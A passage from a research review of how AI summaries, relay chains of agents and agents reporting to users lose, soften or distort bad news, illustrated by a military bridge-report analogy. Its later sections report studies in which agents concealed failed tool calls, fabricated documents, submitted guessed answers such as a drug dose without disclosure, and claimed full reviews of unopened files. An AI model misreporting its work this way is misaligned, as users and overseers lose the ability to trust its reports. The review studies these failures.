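| "Structural concerns at the bridge." | Calmer | She may think lorries can still cross |
| "East pier footing gone. Bridge unusable." | Still grim | She thinks infantry can't cross either |

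A classifier that measures tone would treat the first and third summaries as similar and rate the second as the most faithful, but only the first would give the commander a correct picture. The negativity classifier in the browser audit detected emotional, insulting or strongly critical language, so it could count a plain statement that a bridge has collapsed as neutral. The audit's 34.8 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often a reader would have been misled.

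Xia and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 check every sentence of each summary against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8 percent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. The rest contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. The check is fairly trustworthy, as GPT-5.5 agreed with human labels on 94 percent of 880 sentences. But it covers only what a summary contains, so an accurate summary that said only "The patrol inspected the bridge" would score 100 percent no matter what it left out.

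A commander with forty reports on her desk may use their tone to decide what to read first, starting with the angry one. If an assistant turns a furious warning and a mild complaint into equally flat sentences, she can no longer tell them apart. A patrol leader can avoid this by stating the urgency as a fact, such as the hour the convoy will reach the bridge.

### Events that disappear

The loss of facts is clearer in summaries of people's life stories. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used 154 interviews in which American adults described their lives as chapters of a book. Three small open models (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion) summarised each interview five times. Three psychology researchers who were already working with the interviews read eight of them in full and assessed the summaries.

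The psychologists repeatedly noted that the models left out or glossed over serious events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death. A woman had talked at length about being molested as a child, and the summary didn't mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may be responsible, since developers teach models to be careful with such subjects, but they didn't test this. They conclude that the models tended to describe people's experiences more positively than the people themselves had.

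One example compares a human summary with one by Llama 3.1. A woman recalled that her parents had struggled for money, that both her brothers had severe health problems, and that she had been so overwhelmed during training for her first job that she didn't take it. The human summary includes all of this. Llama 3.1's summary describes a "happy and relatively simple childhood" followed by success at work, and lists gratitude and resilience among her themes. She did say her childhood was happy, but the model left out the difficulties.

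This looks like omission that favours good news, but there are several reasons for caution. The prompt asked the models to focus on how each person finds meaning in life, which invites an uplifting answer. The study measured emotion with word lists, and the judgement about omitted events rests on psychologists' comments on eight interviews. The psychologists first assumed that the summaries covered whole interviews instead of one section, though Subbiah and colleagues still found the pattern after removing the affected comments. Nobody counted how many equally important happy events, such as weddings, the summaries left out. Some errors also made a life look worse. One man had described early success at school and then a slide into addiction linked to his family, but in a summary his whole life had revolved around addiction.

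### Caveats that change the conclusion

A summary can also keep the main point but drop the words that limit it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they came from. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old. Human experts checked whether the summaries had broadened conclusions by turning a finding about certain patients into a claim about a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation.

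Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. With a simple request for a summary, the number rose to 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3. The Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 40, so this result from only 100 abstracts doesn't show that it was free of the problem. Summaries that GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote of full articles had almost five times the odds of a broad conclusion compared with medical experts' summaries of the same articles. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

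In one trial, the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, most of whom were also taking other treatment. Llama 3.3 called it an effective and safe option for young people with the disease. Summaries can overstate bad news in the same way. When a study found that disinformation had harmed its participants' beliefs about climate change, ChatGPT-4 wrote that it undermines people's beliefs in general. Dropping the limits on a claim therefore strengthens it, whether the news is good or bad. In the bridge example, "two lorries crossed safely on Tuesday" might become "the bridge carries lorries". After a flood, that error is far more dangerous than understating the bridge's safety.

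In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether lost caveats change decisions. They used about 300 sections of quarterly reports and about 300 transcripts of investor calls, all from large American companies. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, read each document and judged whether it supported a pessimistic, neutral or optimistic view of the company's shares. The models then judged again from a summary about 4 percent as long.

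When the judging models read the full document a second time, their verdict changed for 7.0 percent of the company reports and 5.7 percent of the calls. When they read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini instead, it changed for 31.5 percent of the reports and 24.9 percent of the calls. The summaries therefore changed far more verdicts than the judges' own inconsistency can explain. But the judges were models, and a human analyst might have noticed that something was missing and gone back to the document.

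Lee and colleagues also split the documents into single facts and labelled each one as headline, context or boilerplate. Context meant the comparisons, caveats and offsetting facts needed to interpret a headline. It made up 25 percent of the facts in the company reports but only 9 percent in their summaries. When the researchers added the missing context back to the summaries that had changed a verdict, they restored the original verdict in 37 percent of cases for the company reports, compared with 16 to 19 percent when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. Much of the damage thus came from the kind of facts left out, though more than half of the changed verdicts stayed changed.

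The changed verdicts weren't due to length alone, either. When the prompt asked GPT-5.4-mini to keep the details needed to interpret each point, its summaries were about the same length but changed 21.2 percent of the verdicts on company reports instead of 31.5 percent.

Of the four summarising models Lee and colleagues compared, some pushed the judges towards pessimism and others towards optimism, even when summarising the same documents. If brigade staff replaced the model that condenses the patrols' reports, the commander's view of the situation could become more hopeful or more gloomy even if nothing had changed on the ground.

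## Relay experiments in which models pass on each other's text

In a layered agent system, one model's summary is the next model's source, so whatever one model leaves out is lost to all the later ones, and the losses can add up. Two relay experiments from 2026 tested how much disappears and got nearly opposite results. In one, where every model was told to pass on the important parts, two thirds of the facts in a short news article disappeared. In the other, where every model was told to pass on everything, twelve facts came through six handovers almost intact.

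### A hundred handovers of a news article

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, sent texts through chains of 100 hops and ran each chain 100 times. Every hop used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, with no memory of earlier hops. At each hop, they told the model to share the important parts of the information with the next AI agent. After the last hop, they told it to share the text with a human reader.

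The first text was an invented 195-word article about the city of Riverside's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. The researchers marked 26 facts in it and checked which ones remained after each hop. On average, 8.8 facts survived all 100 hops, by which point the text had shrunk to about 50 words. Most of the facts that disappeared did so in the first 20 hops, after which the number held steady at about nine.

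If a chain lost a constant share of its facts at each hop, as in the compounding model of hierarchies, a loss of two thirds in 20 hops would leave about a tenth of one fact after 100. Here the model instead apparently removed what it treated as unimportant, then left its own condensed text mostly alone. Agent systems rarely have more than a few layers, so they operate in the early part of the chain, where the loss is fastest.

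The city's name survived in every run, and the City Council was still mentioned in half of them. Dates survived 35 percent of the time and the council's 6–3 vote 30 percent. Percentages, quotations, durations, claims and hedges survived less often. Half of the hedges were gone after a single handover, but that figure rests on only two phrases, "likely to increase" (of the budget) and "acknowledged concerns" (of the mayor). Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that tentative claims reach the end of a chain sounding certain. In this article, though, the claims disappeared as fast as the hedges, so a reader at the end would often not have seen an objection at all.

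Most of the article's bad news was in the details that tended to get lost. A councilman had voted against the plan, called the timeline unrealistic and warned of cost overruns. Some of the good news, such as the 35 new jobs, was lost just as easily. People who read the original answered 81 percent of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for people who read the relayed version. Of the second group, 78 percent could give the cost and 88 percent the share of residents in favour, but only 2 percent knew the number of jobs and 1 percent could name the councilman who had objected. The relayed version described a popular project with no apparent opposition. A general loss of detail explains this as well as a bias towards good news does, since the jobs disappeared as thoroughly as the objector.

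### Certainty drifts to the middle

To study certainty separately, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and body weight. They tried to keep the facts the same and vary only the confidence, from "tentative observation" to "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 (fully hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), the versions scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 hops, all ten were close to 4.4, and the gap between the most and least certain had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60. Cautious texts had become more certain by up to 1.78 points, and confident texts less certain by up to 2.60.

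Suppose one patrol is sure that its bridge will fail and another is only guessing about a different bridge. After enough handovers, both reports would sound moderately confident, and the brigade commander couldn't tell which bridge needs a second look. March and Simon's uncertainty absorption has the same effect, but it happens because people drop their doubts, whereas the models also add doubts to statements that had none.

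A blunt but accurate warning, such as "The bridge cannot carry vehicles", might be toned down less than the blunt sweetener texts were. The most confident of those texts were exaggerated, and a model may tone down exaggerations because they conflict with its training data on sweeteners. The study included no text that was both blunt and plainly accurate, so we can't tell from it whether a chain of models softens a justified warning.

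People trusted the relayed versions more. On a seven-point scale, average trust rose from 3.56 to 4.30 for a hedged text and from 3.19 to 4.36 for an assertive one. Readers also found the confidence of the relayed versions more appropriate, although they were no more willing to use sweeteners. The study compared the relayed texts only with originals that were very cautious or very assertive. Readers may prefer a moderate tone, and might have trusted a person who wrote that way just as much. This is a concern for a commander, who might trust a relayed report whether its original author was guessing or certain.

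The higher ratings don't extend to every kind of text. Readers noticed that something was missing from some relayed texts, though they couldn't know what. They found the relayed library article less informative than the original (2.86 against 3.49) and relayed emotional posts less genuine.

### What happens to anxiety and anger

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote five versions of a social media post, each expressing a different emotion, by someone leaving a job after five years for a new one in Seattle. A language model judged which of the five emotions best described the text and rated its tone from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

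| Emotion in the original | Still recognisable after 100 hops | After the step for a human reader | Tone at the start | Tone after 100 hops | Tone after the step for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% | 1.21 | 2.05 | 5.14 |
| Anger | 94% | 59% | 1.28 | 2.24 | 3.67 |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% | 1.01 | 4.09 | 5.93 |
| Joy | 89% | 92% | 7.00 | 6.81 | 6.80 |
| Hope | 32% | 24% | 7.00 | 6.75 | 6.81 |

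Anxiety and anger lasted about as well as joy, while disgust and hope faded, so whether an emotion lasted did not depend on its being negative. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that basic emotions last longer than complex ones. Their judge had to pick one of the five emotions, so a text with almost no emotion may still have counted as anxious.

The tone ratings shifted more clearly towards the positive. The three negative posts rose by 0.84 to 3.08 points, while the two positive posts fell by 0.25 or less. If the models had only muted emotion, both groups should have moved towards the middle by similar amounts. However, a new job is usually good news, so an anxious post about one can be read cheerfully, while news of a washed-out pier can't. In a companion experiment that varied only the intensity of the emotion, the chain made good news sound worse, with an excited post falling from 5.89 to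 3.01, slightly below neutral.

The final instruction changed the anxious post far more than the hundred hops before it. The post's tone rose by about three points, and the judge called it hopeful in 55 percent of runs. (The paper gives two values for the tone just before this step, 2.05 and 2.55, but the jump is large either way.) The final instruction named a human reader, but it also dropped the request for the important parts, so the change of reader may not be the only cause. If it is the cause, a developer who checked only the messages between agents would see that the alarm was still there and miss its removal in the final message to a human.

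### Six handovers of everything

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested how well models pass on text when the task is to keep all of it. A program generated short briefs about software migration, incident response and logistics, each containing twelve facts such as names, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions. Each model received only the previous message and had to reissue the complete brief. After each of six handoffs, a grading model read only the latest message and answered twelve questions about it, and a program checked the answers against the original facts. The grader was always DeepSeek-v4-flash, which was also the stronger of the two models that passed on the briefs.

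As a relay, DeepSeek-v4-flash kept at least 97.3 percent of the facts after six hops in each of the five formats Zeng tried. The worst format lost about one fact in every three briefs. Nearly all the loss occurred at the first hop, when the model converted the brief into the required format. A partial repeat with another strong model showed the same pattern. The best result came from ordinary prose with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly, which lost no facts in 100 briefs.

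Agents that relay messages usually have other work to do, so Zeng also had each model first explain which part of the brief was most urgent. The messages grew by 24 to 53 percent, but the share of facts preserved changed by less than two percentage points.

The weaker model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, kept only 61 to 82 percent of the facts after six hops. It runs on an ordinary graphics card, and developers who want to save money are using small models to relay messages. A second measure counts the facts whose exact wording survives, so it needs no model to read the messages.

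| Format, with the weaker model | Exact wording kept after hop 1 | Exact wording kept after hop 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, told to convey every fact exactly | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| Form with six fixed headings | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| Lines of subject, predicate and object | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Lines pairing a label with a value | 72.5% | 59.3% |

With the fixed form, the weaker model lost about a sixth of the facts at the first hop but very few after that. Zeng suggests that a fixed heading gives each fact a place where the next model will find it. The headings included "constraints" and "prohibitions", so "no vehicles" would have fitted. The company commander in the bridge example also had a form, but it had no line for piers. A form preserves what its designer expected people to report, and Zeng's briefs contained only facts that fitted the headings, so the experiment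 did not test what happens to facts that don't fit.

Checking the forms' syntax would not have revealed the loss. About 99 percent of the weaker model's forms followed the required syntax, but by the main measure they had already lost a fifth of the facts after one hop.

In prose, the weaker model kept losing facts after the first handover. When told to be exact, it lost about 3 percent of the remaining facts at each further handover, so the loss compounded. With the stronger model, the loss mostly stopped after the first handover. The two models differ in maker, size and how Zeng ran them, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

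### A wrong name travels as well as the right one

Models that pass on everything also pass on mistakes. In chains of the weaker model, Zeng passed a brief through three hops and then continued the chain in two versions, one with the correct name of the person responsible for a task and one with another plausible name in its place. After three more hops, the wrong name remained in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. The correct name survived about as often, in 86 to 100 percent.

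No other fact in the brief pointed to the right person, so no model could have spotted the mistake, as the data-processing inequality implies. The error did not spread to the other eleven facts, which survived about as often with the wrong name as without it. Zeng points out that an error might do more damage if other facts depended on it. If a platoon commander changed "no vehicles" to "light vehicles only", a later model might also change the convoy's departure time or the list of lorries to match.

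The test did not cover stronger models, and a wrong name is neither good news nor bad. Still, the test suggests that faithful relays can preserve a softened report. Once one agent has changed "cannot" to "may not", an instruction to copy everything exactly preserves the softer wording as well as it would have preserved the original.

### Selecting and preserving

The difference in instructions is the most likely reason that one chain kept 34 percent of facts after 100 hops and the other kept 97 percent after six. Models in the first chain were told to share the important parts, so each one had to decide again what to leave out, while models in the second were told to reissue everything. Chain length alone doesn't explain the gap, because most of the first chain's loss came early. However, the texts and models also differed, and neither experiment tried the other's instruction.

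*The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence by rerunning an older experiment in which 15 agents passed a message along a chain with the instruction to transmit it "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message drifted away from the original significantly faster. The drift in another chain, told to be as inaccurate as possible, did not differ reliably from the drift in the chain with no accuracy instruction. This may mean that models are very inaccurate unless told to be accurate, or that the measure, a score for overall similarity of meaning, is too crude to separate the two chains.

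The effect of a relay also depends on what an agent does with a text besides shortening it. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, Fernandez (2026) built a chain of three agents to judge political claims. The first agent wrote a neutral report, the second assessed the report critically, and the third saw only the assessment and chose a verdict on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true". By a measure of how similar texts are in meaning, the neutral report kept true and false claims about as distinguishable as before, while the assessment made them more alike. The test used 500 claims, 100 from each of five levels of truth, and the third agent rated 91 percent of them "half true" or "barely true".

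The same happened to severity. Given descriptions of emergency patients, the chain put most of them in the middle of a five-level scale of urgency. A chain like this would tend to rate both a sound bridge and a collapsed one as a moderate concern, so the commander would worry too much about the first and too little about the second. This would mute good and bad news alike rather than favour good news. But when Fernandez told the second agent to look for features that made a claim credible, the verdicts shifted towards "mostly true" and "true". An agent instructed to find reasons why a route is viable could therefore make reports look better even if it had no tendency to please.

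These experiments are small, most with 50 examples, and the patients were synthetic. Fernandez also had to correct the first version because some English texts had gone through Italian prompts. The correction cut the measured loss of distinctions for political claims from 41.7 to 10.3 percent. Verdicts bunched in the middle with all three OpenAI models that Fernandez tried, and this result is easier to interpret than the percentages.

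Zeng cites *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) for a much worse collapse, in which the accuracy of delegated decisions fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages. The abstract and introduction of the paper's current version don't mention this collapse. They describe agents that report to a coordinator with access to the source records, not a five-stage chain. Fernandez's description of the paper also fits the current text poorly, so the figure may come from an earlier version. Zeng interprets the figure as a case in which each stage transforms the content, but gives no details of the task or the instructions. Without those details, the figure can't count as evidence about relays in general.

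Ao and colleagues describe a service centre that has room for eleven of twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the last. A specialist can report either whether one particular provider is free or whether any provider is free, and both reports are accurate and equally short. If the named provider is free, the coordinator can complete the plan immediately. If the coordinator learns only that some provider is free, it is worth opening the record to find the name. The value of a report therefore depends partly on whether its reader can look further. Readers in this section's relay chains have no way back to the source, and the brigade commander's few lines about "minor infrastructure points" offered none either.

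Agent systems have to select what to pass on, and a subagent's summary of its sources is closer to the library article than to Zeng's briefs, which were short enough to copy in full. The briefs show that a capable model can carry a dozen stated facts through several layers if someone has already decided which facts matter.

### Whether bad news travels worse than good

Every relay that selects what to pass on loses information, but researchers disagree about whether it loses more bad news than good. The oldest and clearest evidence that bad news survives better comes from *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023). The study gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT stories that psychologists had used with people, and asked it to shorten them three times in a row. In one story, a woman flying to Australia sits next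 to a man with a nasty cold but also gets a seat in business class. The share of negative details the model kept was about 12 percentage points higher than the share of positive ones. People had also kept more of the negative details in the earlier experiments. The model also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively. For example, a man "taking" an old woman's bag could be helping her or robbing her, and the model more often made him a thief.

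Warnings had an even bigger advantage. Given statements about a running shoe that a friend was thinking of buying, the model kept the one about sprained ankles and dropped most of the others. A buyer needs to know about the risk of injury, so the model may have been choosing by relevance. Each test used only five chains, and most of the change happened at the first step.

Kuroda and Ito (2025), in *An Examination of the Propagation Characteristics of Bad News among LLM Agents*, found that bad news spread less easily than good news in a community of agents. They presented the work at a Japanese AI conference, and their abstract gives neither the size of the difference nor the model used. They see this as a difference between agents and people, among whom bad news spreads fast, and propose an agent that imitates people more closely.

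*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* covers almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments on Moltbook, a social network whose members are language-model agents. Negative posts drew many more replies than others, but the replies were mostly neutral, and there was little sign of negativity spreading from day to day. However, the agents were replying to posts, not reporting their contents, and a neutral reply may leave all of a post's facts in place.

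| Evidence | What the models handled | What happened to the negative content |
|---|---|---|
| Acerbi and Stubbersfield | One story with good and bad events | The chain kept more of it |
| Kuroda and Ito | News in a community of agents | It spread less easily |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara, emotional posts | One post with one emotion | It stayed recognisable as often as joy in two of three cases, but its tone became more positive |
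| Ghafouri and Ferrara, policy debates | Arguments for and against a proposal | Arguments against survived as often as arguments for |

These results needn't contradict each other, because the experiments measure different things. A chain of models can pass on a bad event but describe it more cheerfully. Agents that are free to decide what to share may also hold back news that they would keep in a summary, as people seem to do. The models differ too, and an early ChatGPT is a poor guide to the models of 2026. One or two experiments of each kind are too few to show which difference matters.

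### An experiment that could settle the direction

The basic design compares two reports that differ only in whether a bridge can carry vehicles. Matching their length and detail isn't enough, because bad news is often also surprising. The map shows a bridge, so a report that it is unusable contradicts what everyone assumes. A model could therefore appear to favour bad news because it keeps surprising facts, or good news because it drops exceptions.

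The experimenter can test whether a model favours good news or drops surprises by reversing the expectation in half the pairs. In those, the map marks the bridge as destroyed, and the patrol finds either that it is or that lorries can still cross. If the model favours good news, it will pass on the bad verdict less reliably in both halves. If it drops surprises, it will be less reliable at passing on the verdict that contradicts the map, whether good or bad.

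The experiment also needs many different reports. A hundred runs of one library article show precisely what happens to that article but tell us little about other texts. If about 60 percent of verdicts survive, detecting a ten-point gap takes around 385 reports of each kind, and a five-point gap around 1,530 (with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of finding the gap). A program can generate these from templates, as Zeng's did.

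After each hop, a separate model that sees only the message should answer the commander's question, whether lorries can cross, with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". The score should be based on these answers, not on tone. An omitted warning counts as "can't tell" and a reversed one as "yes". Two further scores, for severity and certainty, would record both increases and decreases.

The models would have to be told to select what to pass on, at a fixed length, because a chain that keeps 97 percent of everything has almost no room to favour one kind of news. Running the same reports with an instruction to preserve the content would show whether any bias disappears when the models no longer have to choose. The experiment should include several models from different makers, because the summarisers in the audit of company reports pushed readers in opposite directions.

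Four hops would be enough, because the text changed most at the beginning of both Ghafouri and Ferrara's chain and Acerbi and Stubbersfield's. After the fourth, the experimenter would run the final step twice with the same wording, except that one version would name a human reader and the other would name another agent. Comparing the results would show whether the anxious post turned hopeful because of who was going to read it.

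## Experiments on agents that report to a user or a supervising agent

The models in the relay experiments passed on other people's news and had no work of their own to report. An agent that reports to a user or an orchestrator often has bad news about its own work, such as a file it couldn't open or ten documents it never read. Experiments since late 2025 have found that agents frequently leave such news out, even when nobody has asked them to hide it.

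### Requests that could not go to plan

In December 2025, Guo and colleagues published the experiment that gave agentic upward deception its name. They gave agents 200 ordinary office requests in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and arranged for something to go wrong in each. There were 40 requests of each of these kinds:

- The agent had to answer a question from a file, but every tool for opening the file returned an error.
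- The file opened but did not contain the answer.
- The file would not open, but a similarly named file in the same folder, such as a draft, contained a plausible answer.
- The agent had to download a document and then do a further task, but it had no download tool.
- The agent had to download a document that did not exist, and then do a further task.

Their definition compares two scores. A function Φ gives a task 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and it can score either the full record of the agent's actions, τ, or the agent's final report, R. For a goal g, the agent has deceived the user if

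Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

The researchers had broken the tools, so they knew in advance that the record would score 0 and only had to judge whether the report looked like a success. GPT-5 judged the reports for all 11 models. When a file wouldn't open, it sorted reports into those that gave no answer because of the problem, those that gave an answer but disclosed that it was a guess, and those that gave a confident answer without mentioning the problem. Only the last group counted as deceptive.

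| Model | Unreadable file, not reported | Answer not in file, not reported | Answer silently taken from similar file | No download tool, not reported | No download tool, document fabricated | Nonexistent document, not reported | Nonexistent document, fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35.0% | 55.0% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 15.0% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 70.0% | 87.5% | 57.5% | 95.0% | 30.0% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
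| DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus | 72.5% | 80.0% | 55.0% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 65.0% | 80.0% | 72.5% | 52.5% | 12.5% | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 72.5% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 65.0% | 47.5% | 17.5% | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-k2 | 97.5% | 90.0% | 62.5% | 92.5% | 42.5% | 62.5% | 55.0% |
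| GPT-4.1 | 27.5% | 67.5% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 22.5% | 42.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 42.5% | 72.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 67.5% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 62.5% | 25.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| Average | 62.5% | 76.4% | 53.6% | 72.0% | 22.3% | 58.4% | 44.5% |

On average, agents failed to report an unreadable file in 62.5 percent of runs, and in about 45 percent they fabricated a document that did not exist. (The averages for the nonexistent document are calculated from the table's rows; the paper prints slightly higher ones.) Each model's figure is based on 40 requests, so a rate of 62.5 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points, and small differences between models mean little.

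How a model behaves on one kind of request doesn't reliably predict how it behaves on others. Llama 3.1 took its answer from the similar file in only 1 of 40 runs, but it failed to report the missing download tool in 39.

When the document did not exist, GPT-5 said so every time. It still often wrote a substitute file, but it labelled the file as synthetic, which counts as honest. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's work against deception explains this result. But when the document existed and GPT-5 could not download it, GPT-5 failed to report the problem in 72.5 percent of runs, which is about average. In one such run, the user wanted a pension figure from Ford's 2023 annual report. GPT-5's first piece of code already contained the answer "$37.6 billion", and GPT-5 submitted that figure after every attempt to open the report had failed. When a document is real, a model may be able to produce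 a plausible answer from memory, which could make it less likely to disclose a failure.

### Whether "deception" is the right word

An agent's own records can show that it found a problem and did not report it. In one request, the user, a nurse, needs to know a patient's dose of an anticoagulant, and the answer must be either 15 mg or 20 mg. The doctor's order names the drug but gives no dose. GPT-5 wrote a script to search the order, and the script printed that it "cannot determine between 15mg and 20mg". GPT-5 then submitted 20 mg without comment, and a nurse would assume the doctor had chosen that dose.

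Guo and colleagues also count as deception some cases that fit the word less well. In one, a user asked GPT-5 which rule in a guidelines file applied to a comment. GPT-5 put its attempt to open the file and its final answer, "Rule 2.a", in the same block of code, so the answer was fixed before the error message came back. It cited a rule from a file it hadn't read, but at that point there was no known failure to conceal.

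Their definition doesn't require intent, as the everyday sense of deception does, so it would also cover an agent that mistook an error message for a success. The agents reported the problem much more often when told to, so they were evidently able to report it. This doesn't show whether they meant to deceive, because we would expect the same increase both from an agent that conceals failures unless told not to and from one that reads "answer with one of these two options" as a request to add nothing else.

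The results are good evidence that the agent distorted what it reported upward, since its record contained the bad news and its report did not. They are poor evidence of why it did so. The motive makes no difference to the nurse, or to a commander with a convoy waiting, but it matters for the comparison with people, because a subordinate who fears punishment needs a different remedy from one who misunderstands a form.

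The judge was GPT-5, which assessed its own reports along with those of ten other models and may have favoured its own way of writing. However, it gave itself about average scores for unreadable files and files without the answer, so any favouritism was not general. It also only had to decide whether a report mentioned the problem, which is fairly easy.

The hallucination metric deserves less trust because the judge didn't check whether answers were false. When an agent answered a question about a document without reporting that the download had failed, the judge counted the answer as hallucinated unless the agent named web browsing or its own knowledge as the source. A correct figure without a source would therefore have counted as hallucinated. By this measure, 97 percent of such answers were hallucinated when the document existed.

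Model judges are bad at deciding whether an agent has done its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the state of the system afterwards, and found that the rate of false claims varied from 13 to 89 percent between models. In one of the test environments, a suite of everyday apps, the best model judge scored 0.54 at telling false claims from true ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The judges treated longer and more complex series of actions as evidence of success. An orchestrator that reads its subagents' reports is in much the same position as these judges.

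### Forms with no room for failure

Guo and colleagues next changed the instructions for three of the models that had misreported most often.

| Change to the instructions | What the figures measure | DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus | Kimi-k2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed answer format | Problem not reported | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95.0% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| No follow-on task after the download | Failed download not reported | 90.0% → 70.0% | 90.0% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60.0% |
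| No follow-on task after the download | Document fabricated | 52.5% → 52.5% | 51.3% → 56.3% | 40.0% → 46.3% |
| No hints about the document's content | Failed download not reported | 90.0% → 90.0% | 90.0% → 88.8% | 62.5% → 70.0% |
| Told not to guess and to report anomalies | Problem not reported | 63.8% → 25.0% | 83.3% → 50.0% | 77.5% → 30.0% |

Many requests had required an answer in a fixed form, such as one of two options or a single number. Without that requirement, the rate of unreported problems fell by 23 to 40 percentage points. One request told the agent to reply with exactly "Advance to Phase III" or "Terminate Program", based on a memo that wouldn't open. An agent that followed that instruction could not report the failure. The company commander who filled in a form with no line for piers was in a similar position.

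Dropping the follow-on task helped less. With nothing else to report, all three models reported the failed download more often, GLM-4.5 only slightly, but none fabricated fewer documents. Hints about what the document should contain, which might have made it easier to invent, made no consistent difference.

Telling the agents to report anomalies reduced misreporting by 33 to 48 points, but at least a quarter of the problems still went unreported. It isn't clear which requests these figures cover. The paper's text mentions the unreadable files and the files without the answer, but the starting figures for Kimi-k2 and GLM-4.5 equal their averages over all three kinds of file request. The researchers chose models that often misreported, so the same changes might reduce misreporting less in other models.

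Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and had people instead of a model judge the replies. In each of the 100 tasks, the model saw a request and a tool call that had already failed, and only had to write the reply. When the models had no special instructions about failures, 22.8 percent of replies falsely claimed success. A plain instruction to disclose limitations reduced this to 9.3 percent.

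Most of the false claims came from a few kinds of request. The first three models tested made false claims in response to 28.5 percent of requests overall, but 85 percent when the user demanded a choice between given answers. Those requests were a fifth of the total, so they account for 17 of the 28.5 points. Requests that pressed the model to conceal the failure accounted for much of the rest. False claims were almost absent when the request was neutral, was urgent, or suggested which answer the user expected. Task topics differed between these groups, so topic rather than pressure may explain some of the difference. Still, the result agrees with what Guo and colleagues found when they removed the answer format.

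The agents in the two experiments may also have differed in how clearly they could see that something had failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that in 10 to 25 percent of cases after a tool failed, depending on the prompt, agents invented a value or a reason for withholding one. It also found that the rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response was marked as a failure, and that agents reported the failure honestly when told of it. The broken tools in the December 2025 experiment returned odd messages, such as an error about a missing software module or an unrelated folder. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents may treat such messages as minor glitches and carry on.

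### Work that the agents could have finished

Broken tools are unusual, and results from agents that can't do their job may not apply to those that can. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents work they could complete. Each task required reviewing a set of files, for example to plan a software team's next weeks, check mathematical proofs or decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The full set fitted within each model's context. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to explain how they had scoped their review.

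The researchers checked the log to see which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. By this lenient standard, agents still missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of these incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Gap disclosed | Gap not mentioned | Full review claimed |
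|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

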